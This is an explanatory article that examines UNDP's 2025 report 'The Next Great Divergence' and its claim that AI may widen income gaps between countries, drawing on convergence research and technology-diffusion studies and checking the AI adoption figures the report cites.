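# The UNDP report "The Next Great Divergence" and whether AI will widen inequality between countries

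## The report and its central claim

*The Next Great Divergence: Why AI May Widen Inequality Between Countries* is a report on artificial intelligence (AI) and development from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP's bureau for Asia and the Pacific launched it in Bangkok on 2 December 2025. Over the last half-century, many poorer countries have closed part of the gap with richer ones in income, health and education. UNDP warned in its press release for the launch, *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), that AI could undo some of this progress. Countries enter the AI era from such different positions that the gaps could start to grow again without strong policy. The title refers to the "Great Divergence", economic historians' name for the income gap that opened in the nineteenth century between industrializing countries and the rest.

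Most of the report's evidence comes from Asia and the Pacific, home to more than 55% of the world's people. But Philip Schellekens, the bureau's chief economist, stressed to reporters that the message was global, according to UN Geneva's briefing summary (2025). Schellekens also thinks rich countries have a stake in the outcome. Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025) quotes him on how rising inequality would affect security and undocumented migration.

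### Authors, dates and status

The main author is Michael Muthukrishna, a professor of economic psychology at New York University and the London School of Economics (LSE). LSE's announcement, *New report from UNDP* (2025), calls him the "principal author". Schellekens presented the report at the launch and has since been its main public voice.

Some sources give later dates for the December report because of national launches and re-postings. *UNDP: AI may widen inequality*, in the Philippines' Daily Tribune, gives 18 March 2026 as the release date, and UNDP's download page, *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), is dated 19 May 2026. The Tribune's figures match UNDP's older summary page almost word for word.

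Behind the main volume stand nine background papers, which UNDP (2025) also published together as a book of some 210 pages. The first four deal with people, the next three with the economy and the last two with government:

- *Seeing the Unseen*, on gaps in data: Catherine Tucker and Nan Clement (Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MIT)
- *AI and Human Security*: Shen Zhou (University of Science and Technology of China) and Xufeng Zhu (Tsinghua University)
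- *AI and the Climate Crisis*: Xian Hu and Chen Fang, guided by Jian Zhang (Tsinghua)
- *People-Centric AI for Conserving Biodiversity*: Sara Beery (MIT)
- *AI for Productivity and Empowerment*: Muthukrishna and Iyad Rahwan (Max Planck Institute for Human Development)
- *The Macroeconomic Consequences of AI*: Shahid Yusuf (George Washington University)
- *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia*: Sarayu Natarajan, Kunal Raj Barua, Supratik Mitra, Nighat and Sagnik Sanyal (Aapti Institute)
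- *Exploring the Potential of AI to Usher in a New Governance Paradigm*: Urvashi Aneja, Aarushi Gupta and Sasha John (Digital Futures Lab)
- *AI for the Next Generation of Public Services*: Zheng Liang, Shuyang Sheng, Zhenming Huang and Shangrui Wang (Tsinghua)

Only Yusuf's paper is about whole economies, which is a little surprising given how much of the headline claim concerns countries' incomes.

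The book of papers opens with a disclaimer that its findings "do not represent the official position of the UNDP" or of the member states on UNDP's Executive Board, and that the views in each paper are those of its authors alone. In its publicity, UNDP calls the work a "flagship report" and issues a call to action in its own name. This is consistent with the disclaimer, since UN bodies often promote work that they decline to adopt as policy, but a newspaper that attributes the findings to the UN goes further than the disclaimer allows.

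### The other UNDP report on AI

Seven months earlier, UNDP had published a different report on AI, and some journalists have conflated the two. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), subtitled *A matter of choice: People and possibilities in the age of AI*, belongs to a global series from a separate office directed by Pedro Conceição. The series continues independently of the Bangkok report, and its 2026 edition is about nature. However, UNDP's *Racing Ahead or Left Behind* (2025), a post published before the December launch, describes the Bangkok report as a regional report that builds on the global one.

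The two differ in mood. A news story from UN Geneva (2025) described the global report as "strikingly upbeat" about AI, despite gloomy figures on nearly everything else. According to a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the global report found that progress had stalled in every region and that inequality between rich and poor countries was growing. If that is right, some of the divergence began before AI had much time to contribute to it.

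Coverage of *The Next Great Divergence* often cites a survey that belongs to the global report. UNDP's Human Development Report Office commissioned it, and interviewers questioned about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the method slides in UNDP's *A matter of choice*. They phoned people everywhere except Germany and the United States, where people answered online. The survey used 36 languages, and the 21 countries hold 63% of the world's population. Around 60% of respondents expected AI to improve their work. In countries with low and medium levels of development, 70% expected it to make them more productive.

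Abraham's Gulf News story, *UN report warns AI may widen gap between rich and poor*, is an example of this mix-up. It presents the December findings as UNDP's "new Human Development Report", with Muthukrishna as lead author and the survey as part of the research. The mistake affects the argument because the survey recorded people's hopes for AI, which are not evidence of how AI affects the gap between Bangladesh and Germany.

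### Three ideas the argument needs

The first is the general-purpose technology. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) explains in its magazine that such a technology has many uses and raises productivity throughout the economy. Electricity and computing are examples. These technologies also prompt further inventions. Economists expect their full effect to take a long time, because so much else has to change first. Tucker and Clement, in UNDP's book of background papers, describe how this happened with electricity. At first people used it mostly for lighting. Factory owners tried it here and there in buildings laid out for steam power, with modest results. Economies got the full benefit only after owners had rebuilt their factories for electric power.

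If most of the gain comes from the rebuilding, AI could widen inequality between countries, because those with money, engineers and reliable institutions will rebuild sooner. A poor country may get the same chatbot on the same day and still wait decades for most of the gain.

The second idea, human development, means growth in what people are able to do and be. UNDP uses it as an alternative to judging countries by income alone, and measures it with the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person. Divergence in UNDP's sense therefore covers more than money. If two countries grew apart in life expectancy while their incomes drew closer, that would be a loss by the report's standard.

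Inequality between countries is the difference in their average incomes or lifespans, and it can move in the opposite direction from inequality among people within a country. Suppose average income is $50,000 in one country and $1,000 in another. If software firms in the poorer country's capital make a few people rich and the national average doubles, the gap between the countries narrows from fifty-fold to twenty-five-fold, while the poorer country's villages fall further behind its capital.

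In *The Next Great Divergence*, the slide deck on the report, Schellekens (2025) asks for this shift of attention from inequality within countries to inequality between them. Some of the most quoted figures in the report's own materials still compare women with men, or young workers with older ones, in the same labour market. Those figures support the central claim only if the harm falls more heavily on poorer countries, which needs separate evidence.

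### How the report divides up the subject

Schellekens's deck sorts AI's effects into three channels, each with benefits ("dividends") and harms ("disruptions"). The first channel is people, meaning health, education, security and the environment. Its dividends include AI tutors and quick disease screening, and its disruptions include welfare systems that automatically exclude anyone without a digital identity. The second channel is the economy, where the dividends are faster growth and new industries and the disruption is lost jobs. Call centres and factory work are the chief worries because poor countries have so often grown richer through them. The last channel is governance. UNDP's favourite good example is Bangkok's Traffy Fondue platform, which has processed nearly 600,000 reports of everyday problems from citizens. The bad example is an automated decision to refuse somebody a benefit,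 with no reasons given and no way to appeal.

Two gaps appear in all three channels. The "capability gap" is countries' unequal ability to obtain AI's benefits. The "vulnerability gap" is their unequal exposure to its harms and their unequal means of absorbing them. As an economic example of the capability gap, Schellekens describes leading economies capturing the productivity boom while latecomers lack the digital systems to take part. The vulnerability gap appears when people lose their jobs. Rich countries can pay to retrain them, whereas Viet Nam and the Philippines face losses in exposed industries without the budgets to cushion them.

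### The argument, step by step

UNDP does not set the argument out in numbered form, but it comes apart fairly cleanly into five premises and a conclusion.

1. Past general-purpose technologies first widened the gaps between countries. Catching up came later, and only for countries able to invest and adapt.
2. Countries meet AI from very unequal starting points.
3. Countries with more skills, power supply, computing and sound institutions will gain more from it.
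4. Countries with less of these will suffer more of the harm.
5. The forces that could help poorer countries catch up are weaker than the forces that pull countries apart.
6. So, unless governments act, AI may widen inequality between countries.

The first premise, which CADE's *AI and inequality* draws out in its summary of the main volume, is an argument from precedent, and it is only suggestive. Rahwan and Muthukrishna give a counterexample in their own background paper, the standard shipping container. It made sea freight cheap, which allowed China, Japan, South Korea and Malaysia to sell to the world, and export-led growth lifted millions of people out of poverty. The container was a more modest technology than the steam engine, and it needed the right policies around it. But it helped poorer countries gain on richer ones, so history alone can't establish whether AI will widen or narrow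 the gap.

Nobody seriously disputes the second premise. The January 2026 article *The Next Great Divergence*, which the Brookings Institution published first and UNDP lists under Muthukrishna's name, puts income in Singapore at nearly two hundred times that in Afghanistan. About a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline. The third and fourth premises are claims about who gains and who loses, which researchers can check country by country.

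Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not yet follow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rich country grows by 1.5% a year and a poor one by 4.5%, so the poor country is catching up. If AI adds 2 percentage points to the rich country's growth and only half a point to the poor country's, the split is very unequal and the third premise is clearly true. Yet the poor country now grows by 5% and the rich one by 3.5%, so the gap still narrows, only more slowly. The catching-up would end only if AI also harmed the poor country, for example by eliminating call-centre jobs and so lowering its growth by a full point instead of raising it. Both countries would then grow at 3.5%.

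This is why the fifth premise matters so much. It weighs the ways AI could widen the gap between countries against the ways it could narrow it. UNDP acknowledges in the report that AI can "help latecomers catch up", a line Kurtenbach (2025) quotes for the Associated Press in *UN warns about AI becoming another ‘Great Divergence’*. The main hope is leapfrogging, or skipping an older technology and going straight to a newer one, as many countries did when they took up mobile phones without ever laying landlines everywhere. Rahwan and Muthukrishna think AI might likewise ease a shortage of doctors or teachers.

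*The Next Great Divergence* also cautions that leapfrogging is not assured, because it takes local investment, data that cover the local population and officials able to regulate the systems. Without these, the report predicts a split between "AI-empowered" countries, which shape the technology and take most of the gains, and "AI-dependent" ones, which buy foreign products that they can neither improve nor govern. At the launch, Kanni Wignaraja, UNDP's regional director, said that with AI, countries cannot rely on "the same pace of catch-up" as before (UNDP, *Experts call for people-first AI strategies*, 2025).

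These are reasons to take the fifth premise seriously, but they are not a measurement. Schellekens writes in the deck that "centrifugal forces", which drive countries apart, are "likely to dominate". In the January article on UNDP's site, the same forces only "may dominate". Neither text quantifies the forces for divergence or for catching up.

### "May widen" and "is heralding"

The shift from "likely" to "may" is typical of how UNDP has presented the claim. The report's title uses "may", and the press release uses "could" and "may". On the summary page for *The Next Great Divergence*, UNDP calls the divergence a "potential period of rising inequality" and says it is not inevitable, but also says AI is "likely to deepen divides" if countries lack inclusive foundations. UNDP made its strongest claim in a post before the launch, where it described a period of rising inequality as "already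 upon us" unless countries act now. The condition is odd because acting now cannot prevent a period that has already begun.

Schellekens told the press in Geneva, without hedging, that "AI is heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries", the Khaleej Times reported. The economist was much more careful in Bangkok, telling the launch audience that nobody has a crystal ball and that the aim was to map "plausible pathways" between hysteria and hype. The deck opens with Thomas Edison's confident prediction that film would put an end to reading, as a warning about forecasts. Schellekens also said at the Geneva briefing that countries could still avoid divergence if they took the right steps, according to UN Geneva.

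One can reconcile these statements by reading the Geneva sentence as a forecast of what happens if governments do nothing. But the wording determines what would count as evidence. The claim that AI "may" widen inequality is hard to disprove, since almost any powerful technology may do so. Adding "without policy" makes it even harder, because every government has some AI policy, and people can credit that policy if the gaps keep narrowing. Facts could count against only the version on Schellekens's slide, that the forces for divergence are likely to win.

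## How inequality between countries is measured, and its history

Whether inequality between countries is growing depends on the measure, and the common measures can move in opposite directions over the same years. If a rich country has an average income of $50,000 and a poor one has $2,500, the ratio between them is 20 and the absolute gap is $47,500. If average income then grows by 2% a year in the rich country and 4% in the poor one, the rich country gains $1,000 per person in the first year and the poor one gains $100, so the absolute gap widens even though the poor country is growing twice as fast. After about 36 years, the ratio has halved to 10, but the absolute gap has almost doubled to about $92,000. The gap keeps widening until about 119 years after the start, then begins to close.

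When economists talk about convergence, they usually mean the ratio between countries' incomes, or a statistic built from such ratios. That seems right for UNDP's question, because by the absolute measure a very poor country can do everything well for a century and still be falling behind. The absolute gap does matter for some purposes, such as comparing what two governments can afford to spend on data centres.

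### How large AI's effect would have to be

The halving time is ln 2 divided by ln(1.04/1.02), or about 36 years. The formula depends only on the two growth rates, so AI affects the halving time only if it changes one rate relative to the other. The table applies invented AI effects to the same two countries.

| AI adds to yearly growth (rich, poor) | Rich country grows | Poor country grows | Ratio of 20 |
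|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2% | 4% | halves in about 36 years |
| 2 points, 0.5 points | 4% | 4.5% | halves in about 145 years |
| 3 points, 0.5 points | 5% | 4.5% | doubles in about 145 years |

In the middle row, the ratio is about 17 after 36 years, compared with 10 without AI. Inequality is therefore lower than today but higher than it would have been without AI. UNDP's phrase "may widen inequality" could refer to either comparison, but "divergence" properly describes only the last row. For the countries to diverge, AI has to add over 2 percentage points more to the rich country's growth than to the poor country's, because the poor country starts out growing 2 points faster.

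How large that lead is in reality therefore matters a great deal.

### Prices and the 200-fold range

Comparing incomes also requires a common currency, and the choice of exchange rate can change the ratio between them severalfold. Goods that countries trade cost roughly the same everywhere, but haircuts and rent are much cheaper in poor countries, so market exchange rates make poor people look poorer than they are. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity (PPP), which compares what incomes can buy. *Divergence, Big Time* (Pritchett, 1997) roughly estimates that an income of $70 at market rates was worth $250 in purchasing power.

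UNDP's most striking figure, the nearly 200-fold range between Singapore and Afghanistan, appears to use market exchange rates. Schellekens takes it from the World Bank's database without specifying the rate, and presents it as the widest range of any region. If Pritchett's correction applied to Afghanistan today and Singapore needed none, the range would shrink to about 56-fold, which is still enormous. However, the range compares only two extremes, one of them a city-state, so it could double or halve without much changing for the billions of people in between.

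### Catching up on average, and a shrinking spread

With more than a hundred countries, economists test for convergence with a regression:

growth of country *i* = α + β × log(starting income of country *i*) + error

If β is negative, poorer countries grew faster on average, which economists call beta-convergence. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) estimated β over successive ten-year periods. With growth measured in per cent a year, β was about +0.5 in 1985–95 and −0.7 in 2005–15. The natural log of 20 is about 3, so a country twenty times poorer than another typically grew about 1.5 points a year more slowly in the first period and about 2.1 points faster in the second. The 2-point lead in the worked example is therefore realistic, but for a decade in which poorer countries caught up unusually fast.

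The estimated growth advantage of poorer countries is smaller over a longer period. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) covers 124 countries from 2000 to 2019. Its estimate implies that a country twenty times poorer than another grows about 1.2 percentage points a year faster. At that rate, the average developing country would need about 170 years to close half the gap between its income and its "steady state", the income level towards which its economy is heading.

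Sigma-convergence is a decline in the spread of incomes across countries, usually measured by the standard deviation of log incomes. Beta-convergence doesn't guarantee it. Suppose poor countries grow faster on average because half of them boom while the other half collapse. The regression would show catching up, but the spread could widen. In the real data, the spread began to shrink later than poor countries began to catch up. Patel and colleagues find that it fell only after the 2008 financial crisis, while Kremer and colleagues date the start of the decline to the early 2000s.

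### China and India

All the results so far count each country once, so Lesotho matters as much as India. That suits a question about how countries develop, but it describes the world's people poorly. Weighting countries by population fixes this, but gives China and India a very large influence on the results.

Paul and Sumner, of the University of Manchester and King's College London, measure inequality between countries with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all countries have the same average income and approaches 1 as one country gets all the income. When they count countries equally, the coefficient falls from around 0.60 in 1990 to 0.52 in 2015. When they weight countries by population, it falls much more, from 0.68 to 0.44. Both measures have been flat since. Without China and India, however, the weighted figure rose from about 0.55 in 1990 to over 0.62 in 2024.

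Paul and Sumner conclude that the convergence is largely an artefact of growth in China and India. That is true of the population-weighted measure, but growth in two countries can't explain the convergence in the unweighted measure, which counts every country equally. Many smaller countries must have gained ground too. The most likely reason the two results differ is that some populous poor countries did badly, which greatly affects the weighted measure but barely changes the unweighted one.

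None of these measures captures what happens inside countries. *Growing Pains?*, a published comment on Kremer and colleagues' paper, mainly objects that inequality within countries rose as countries converged, which makes the convergence less welcome news for the world's poor than it seems.

### From rough equality to a 45-fold ratio

Schellekens starts the history in 1800, with "almost no income gap" between the world's regions. That is about right for regions, but individual countries already differed more. According to Project Syndicate's *In Search of Convergence*, average income in the richest country in 1776, probably the Netherlands, was about four times that of the poorest, which is a tiny gap by modern standards.

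In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the richest parts of Asia kept up with the richest parts of Europe until surprisingly late. In a preface written some twenty years later, Pomeranz provisionally accepts newer estimates that put the divergence a little earlier. Around 1700, China's income per person was probably close to the European average, and the Yangzi Delta, its richest region, was roughly level with the Netherlands. Britain and the Netherlands then pulled ahead during the eighteenth century, mostly because a population boom pushed Chinese incomes down. Dutch income in 1800–07 was only 5% above its peaks in the 1590s and 1640s. Pomeranz considers the start of sustained growth, after 1800, the more important divergence.

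Most poor countries have no income statistics going back to 1870, so Pritchett estimated the lowest income a country could have had then. Pritchett settled on $250 a year in 1985 prices. Nobody had observed a consistently lower standard of living anywhere, and at that income people would have eaten about 1,600 calories a day on average, a level that modern countries have recorded almost only in famines and other catastrophes. American income roughly quadrupled between 1870 and 1960, so a poor country that kept pace would have had at least $1,000 by 1960. But 42 of the 125 countries with data were below that, so they must have grown more slowly than the United States.

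On this basis, the ratio between the richest and the poorest country's incomes rose from 8.7 in 1870 (nearer 8.3 on Pritchett's own dollar figures) to 38.5 in 1960 and 45.2 in 1990. The standard deviation of log incomes also rose, from 0.51 in 1870 to 1.06 in 1990. The 1870 figures assume a minimum income of $250. If the poorest countries were better off than that, they fell behind by even more.

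Over the same period, 17 countries that are rich today converged strongly with one another. Pritchett warns against reading much into this. If researchers select countries because they are rich now, any that started poor must have caught up, and Argentina, which went from relatively rich to poor, is left out.

### The catching-up and the dispute over it

The next table gives Patel and colleagues' averages for annual percentage growth in income per person. Each country has equal weight, and the researchers re-sorted the countries at the start of each decade.

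| Decade | Low-income | Middle-income | High-income | Low minus high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 2.01 | 2.98 | 3.52 | −1.51 |
| 1970s | 1.04 | 2.08 | 2.79 | −1.75 |
| 1980s | 0.26 | 0.57 | 1.99 | −1.73 |
| 1990s | 1.29 | 0.11 | 2.40 | −1.11 |
| 2000s | 3.31 | 4.70 | 1.82 | +1.49 |
| 2010s | 2.84 | 2.82 | 2.19 | +0.65 |

These numbers conflict with one of UNDP's background claims, which PM Global's *New UNDP report warns AI could widen global inequality* (2025) relays as half a century of slow convergence. UNDP's claim also covers health and education, where convergence may well have lasted longer. But in income, the average poor country was falling behind until the 1990s. American income, for example, was 17 times India's in 1950, nearly 30 times in 1990 and 9 times in 2017. In the slide deck, Schellekens calls the convergence "selective" and "only great for some", which fits the data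 better than the publicity does.

The last column also matters for the AI argument because it shows that low-income countries grew only 0.65 points faster than rich ones in the 2010s. If that lead is normal, the average low-income country would fall further behind once AI added 0.7 points more to growth in rich countries than in poor ones. That is about a third of the difference needed in the worked example.

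Economists disagree about how significant the turn in the 1990s was, partly because they measure growth from different starting dates. Johnson and Papageorgiou, whose 2020 review Kremer and colleagues discuss, measure growth from 1960 onwards and find no convergence, because decades of divergence offset the decades of convergence. Kremer and colleagues use a moving ten-year window and find a steady trend towards convergence since about 1990. These results can both be true, but the moving window is better at detecting a change. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that the change could still be a "blip", caused for example by high commodity prices, though it remains when they exclude resource-rich countries.

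Acemoglu and Molina (2022), in *Comment*, object that countries differ permanently in ways the simple regression omits, so each needs its own baseline (a fixed effect). With these baselines added, they find that about 88% of countries converge towards their own long-run levels, and they attribute the apparent change in the 1990s to a shift in statistical bias. In reply, Kremer and colleagues argue that the baselines absorb the differences between countries that Kremer and colleagues want to study. When they let the baselines vary by decade, they find that the baselines have moved closer together since 1990.

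Acemoglu and Molina may well be right about causal questions, but UNDP's question is descriptive, and the simple regression seems the better tool for it. If Bangladesh converges quickly to its own permanently low baseline, it does not narrow its gap with Germany.

Both teams also find stronger convergence when they leave out sub-Saharan Africa, and Patel and colleagues find it much weaker without Asia. Frankema's *From the Great Divergence to South-South divergence* argues that the important split is now between developing countries. Relative differences in income have widened across 105 developing countries since 1950, while they narrowed across 40 richer ones. In 1990 more than four in five of the world's extremely poor people lived in Asia, and by 2020 about two in three lived in Africa. AI could also widen the gaps between developing countries, with Viet Nam gaining on Germany while Afghanistan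 falls behind both.

The gap between countries also narrows when rich countries stagnate. In *Convergence from Above*, an IMF working paper, Imam (2026) estimated the income that each country's investment, population and education would predict, and found that countries above their predicted level tended to grow slowly afterwards. By his estimate, close to a third of the convergence between 1960 and 2019 came from slow growth near the top. The predicted levels are only a proxy, so the exact share is uncertain. But if it is roughly right, AI could undo a good part of the convergence by reviving growth in places like Japan and Germany, without making anyone in a poor country worse off. UNDP would have to count that as divergence, though it would be much less alarming than divergence that starts with call centres closing in Manila.

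The economists Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan give the most pessimistic account. They studied 173 countries and found that the income gap between North and South had grown by 170% to 270% since 1960, according to AlphaGalileo's *Global North-South income gap has widened dramatically*. The size of the increase suggests that this is a gap in dollars. If so, it could have grown even while the ratio of Northern to Southern incomes fell, as in the worked example.

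### Where convergence stands in 2026

By Paul and Sumner's measures, poor countries had stopped catching up with rich ones by about 2015, and the pandemic then hit poor countries harder. Nearly 90% of advanced economies now have higher income per person than before the pandemic, while over a quarter of developing economies have lower, according to the World Bank's *Global recovery* (2026). In January, the World Bank (2026) expected income per person in developing economies to grow by 3% this year, about a percentage point below the 2000–2019 average.

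By June the outlook was worse. War in the Middle East had driven up energy prices, and the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) described nearly a decade of lost convergence for developing economies outside China and India. The Bank expects these economies to make no progress in catching up with advanced economies between the start of COVID-19 and 2028. The World Bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook* reports that almost half of all developing economies have failed to narrow the gap since 2019. Fortune (2026) reported the Bank's forecast that a third of low-income economies will end 2026 poorer than they were just before the pandemic.

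China is again the big exception. Its income per person, adjusted for purchasing power, rose from 29.2% of the American level in 2021 to 33.5% in 2026, according to interest.co.nz.

UNDP is warning about the reversal of a trend that has already stalled for many countries. The stall makes the warning more plausible, because a small push could turn it into divergence. But it also means that if gaps widen over the next few years, it will be hard to show that AI was responsible, since debt, war and energy prices will be competing explanations. The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, even lists AI among the forces that could make the 2030s much better for developing countries, provided they prepare.

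### Did industrial technology cause the Great Divergence?

UNDP's precedent for AI is the nineteenth-century split between countries, which Schellekens attributes in the January article to the steam engine and mechanized production. Few historians would deny that these contributed, but they dispute why the machines appeared and spread where they did. The answer affects how much we can learn about AI from the episode.

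Pomeranz argues that by the eighteenth century, the crowded parts of both Europe and China were running short of land for food, fibre and fuel. Britain escaped this shortage because it had accessible coal to replace firewood, and because the Americas supplied goods that would otherwise have taken up European fields. On this account, the Yangzi Delta fell behind because it lacked coal and colonies, not because it was badly run or backward. The lesson for AI would be that a country with skilled people and working markets can still lose out because it lacks some physical input, which today might be electricity or chips.

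Robert Allen's explanation, which Pomeranz also discusses, adds wages as a factor. Early steam engines burned so much fuel that they paid for themselves only when pumping water out of British mines, where coal was cheap and labour expensive. Once engineers had a market, they kept improving the engine until it was also worth using in many countries without these prices. This precedent offers some hope, but if AI follows the same course, much depends on how quickly it becomes cheap enough to be worth using in a country where a clerk earns a few dollars a day.

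Other explanations emphasise Europe's often violent dealings overseas, which brought in industrial techniques and opened up markets. If conquest and slavery caused much of the gap between countries, the steam engine is a poor guide to AI, because a technology would not produce the same gap without the same coercion. The nearest modern equivalent would be economic dependence on foreign AI companies. This resembles UNDP's fear of "AI-dependent" countries, but buying AI services is different from being ruled by an empire, so the comparison needs a separate argument.

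Pomeranz thinks a divergence in the 1700s came too late to fit older theories that property rights or Christianity gave Europe a permanent advantage, since that advantage should have shown up centuries earlier. This is a good objection to theories in which institutions work alone, but a weaker one to the view that institutions mattered once there were machines to adopt. If that view is correct, the precedent is worrying for badly governed countries today, though perhaps less so than it would have been in 1985. Kremer and colleagues found that many policies and institutions in poorer countries have since moved towards those of richer ones.

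These explanations can be combined. *A reassessment of the Great Divergence debate* (2019), a review of the research, treats geography, institutions and luck as compatible causes and concludes that the split was never inevitable, though it became more likely over time. Whatever the combination, technology alone was not enough to cause the split, and UNDP's premise is most defensible when stated that way. Schellekens also points to poor countries' late adoption and light use of new machines, which would fit this combined explanation.

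Computers fit the premise less well. They too are a general-purpose technology, but the internet and mobile phones spread across the world in the same decades that poor countries began to catch up. Gaps were widening in the 1970s and 1980s, and a defender of UNDP could argue that the computer age began then, so that computing also brought divergence first and catching-up later. But the divergence of those years disappears when Kremer and colleagues leave out countries whose economies shrank over a decade, which suggests that poor countries fell behind because of economic collapses in particular countries, not because of computers.

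## How widely and how intensively countries use AI

Cotton-spinning machinery took an average of about 130 years after its invention to reach a given country, and the internet took about six. Yet incomes in rich and poor countries diverged over the last two centuries, even as new technologies reached poor countries much sooner. Schellekens raises this puzzle only on a backup slide at the end of the deck. It deserves more prominence, because the research behind it is probably the best historical support for UNDP's argument.

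### Why incomes diverged when technology arrived sooner

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) distinguishes between adoption lag and intensity of use. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Intensity of use is how much the country uses the technology after that. Schellekens's slide describes intensity as use per person compared with wealthy countries. Comin and Mestieri's own measure first removes the effect of income on demand, so a poor country scores low only if it uses a technology less than its income would predict.

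The records cover 25 technologies in 139 countries, from steamships to mobile phones. Some measure output, such as tons of steel from a certain kind of furnace, and others measure equipment, such as the number of computers. Plotted over time on a log scale, use of a technology climbs steeply at first and then flattens. If one country's curve has the same shape as another's but runs forty years behind, its adoption lag is forty years longer. A country has lower intensity if its curve flattens at a lower level.

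Comin and Mestieri use the bend in the curve to distinguish late adoption from less intensive use. A country whose curve is still flattening quickly must have adopted the technology recently. This works only if the curves have the same shape everywhere, an assumption they tested and could not reject for 94% of the country-technology pairs. They also discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. Most of the implausible ones came from records that didn't cover the bend.

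They then compared 17 "Western" countries, including Japan, with the rest of the world. For a technology invented in 1820, their trend lines imply a lag of about 37 years in the West and 79 years elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, the lags are about 11 and 14 years, so the difference shrinks from four decades to about three years. But the gap in intensity of use widened. Non-Western countries used the 1820 technology about 55% as intensively as the West, and the 1983 technology only about a quarter as intensively.

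Comin and Mestieri put these trends into a model of economic growth to see how they affected incomes. In the historical data, average Western income was 1.9 times average non-Western income in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the ratio grew about 3.9-fold. The table shows how much the ratio grew in their simulations.

| Simulation, 1820–2000 | Growth in the income ratio |
|---|---|
| Lags and intensity both follow their estimated trends | 2.95-fold |
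| Lags shrink, but the intensity gap stays at its early level | almost none |
| The intensity gap widens, but lags stay at their early level | 3.5-fold |
| Neither changes | 2.1-fold |

The first row is the source of Comin and Mestieri's headline result that technology accounts for 75% of the divergence. Their earlier working paper put the figure at 80%. In the nineteenth century, the slow arrival of technology in poor countries caused about half of the divergence. In the twentieth, technology arrived faster, which helped poor countries, but they still fell behind because they used so little of it.

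There are reasons for caution in applying this to AI. Comin and Mestieri say they are not trying to explain why use diverged. Low intensity of use could reflect bad roads, scarce credit or interest groups blocking a technology, and some of these would also hold incomes down in other ways. Their income data also end in 2000, about when poor countries began to catch up.

The trend toward a wider intensity gap is also loose. A technology's year of invention explains only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West, compared with 41% of the variation in lags. Comin and Mestieri find that a steady decline in intensity fits better than a single lasting drop around 1860, but the averages for individual technologies don't look very steady. Average intensity in their sample was about 27% of the Western level for cars and 47% for the internet, though this comparison is rough because the sample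 of countries differs between technologies. The trend is weak support for expecting AI to be more unequal than every earlier technology, because the internet and mobile phones didn't clearly follow it.

### Electric light and electric factories

Comin and Mestieri date the invention of electricity to 1882. It reached the average country 47 years later, and the average country then used it about 48% as intensively as the West. Even intensity of use doesn't capture how much users benefit. In Tucker and Clement's example of the steam-era factory, an owner could have electricity for years and get little from it.

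A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that drove the machines through long shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand near the shafts. If the owner replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, the layout stayed the same. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. A count of electrified factories would have included both kinds of factory, and measuring their electricity use might not have shown much difference between them either.

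A country's AI use per person is the share of people who use AI multiplied by the average use per user. Nearly all the country figures in UNDP's publicity measure the share. They are useful, but they are closer to a measure of how many people use AI at all than of how far businesses have reorganized their work around it.

The adoption lag for AI seems very short, since a chatbot can reach every country with an internet connection on the day of its release, unless the company or the government blocks it. The lag can still be about a year, because Comin and Mestieri's model defines it by the best version of a technology in use, and people in a poor country may mostly use last year's free model while foreign competitors pay for this year's. A year is far shorter than the lag for steamships, but AI also improves much faster than steamships did.

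### Tracing UNDP's figures

According to the summary page from Schellekens's bureau, AI has reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and nearly 70% of them live in developing countries. Two in three people use AI in some high-income economies, compared with close to 5% in many low-income countries. The page gives no source for these figures.

The 1.2 billion figure most likely comes from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, which counts everyone who used AI tools over a period of less than three years. That total includes people who tried a chatbot once in 2023 and never used one again. Microsoft estimated that 15.1% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the first half of 2025, or about 800 million of the roughly 5.3 billion people that age. The 1.2 billion could also come from multiplying 15.1% by the whole world population, which gives about the same number. Either way, 800 million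 is the better figure for how many working-age people were using AI in early 2025.

The 70% fits Microsoft's data well. In the same half-year, the rate was 22.9% in the "Global North" and 13.1% in the "Global South". For these to average 15.1%, the South must have about 80% of the world's working-age people. Out of every 100 working-age people in the world, then, 4.6 are AI users in the North and 10.5 are AI users in the South, which puts 69% of users in the South.

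The 70% and the 5% can both be true because low-income countries have less than a tenth of the world's people. Suppose 8 of the 80 Southerners live in countries where 5% use AI. They account for only 0.4 of a user, and the other 72 people would account for the remaining users if just 14% of them used AI. The users in developing countries are mostly in places like China, India and Brazil. A country like Malawi could have almost no users while barely changing the total.

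The South's 70% share of AI users is lower than the 80% it would have if people everywhere were equally likely to use AI. UNDP also states that Asia and the Pacific has more than half of the world's AI users, but that is roughly the region's share of the world's people. The regional total also hides differences between countries, since it includes both Singapore and Afghanistan.

UNDP's claim that two in three people in some high-income countries use AI was a bit high when it was published. The leaders in Microsoft's first report were the United Arab Emirates at 59.4% and Singapore at 58.6%. The Emirates reached 64% by the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft (2026), and passed two-thirds in early 2026. An infographic on UNDP's page has a more serious error. It omits the word "some", implying that two in three people across high-income countries use AI, when the average for the North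 was about one in four. UNDP's figure of "close to 5%" is plausible, as Microsoft's first report put some of the least developed countries in Africa and Asia below 10%.

### The gap from 2025 to 2026

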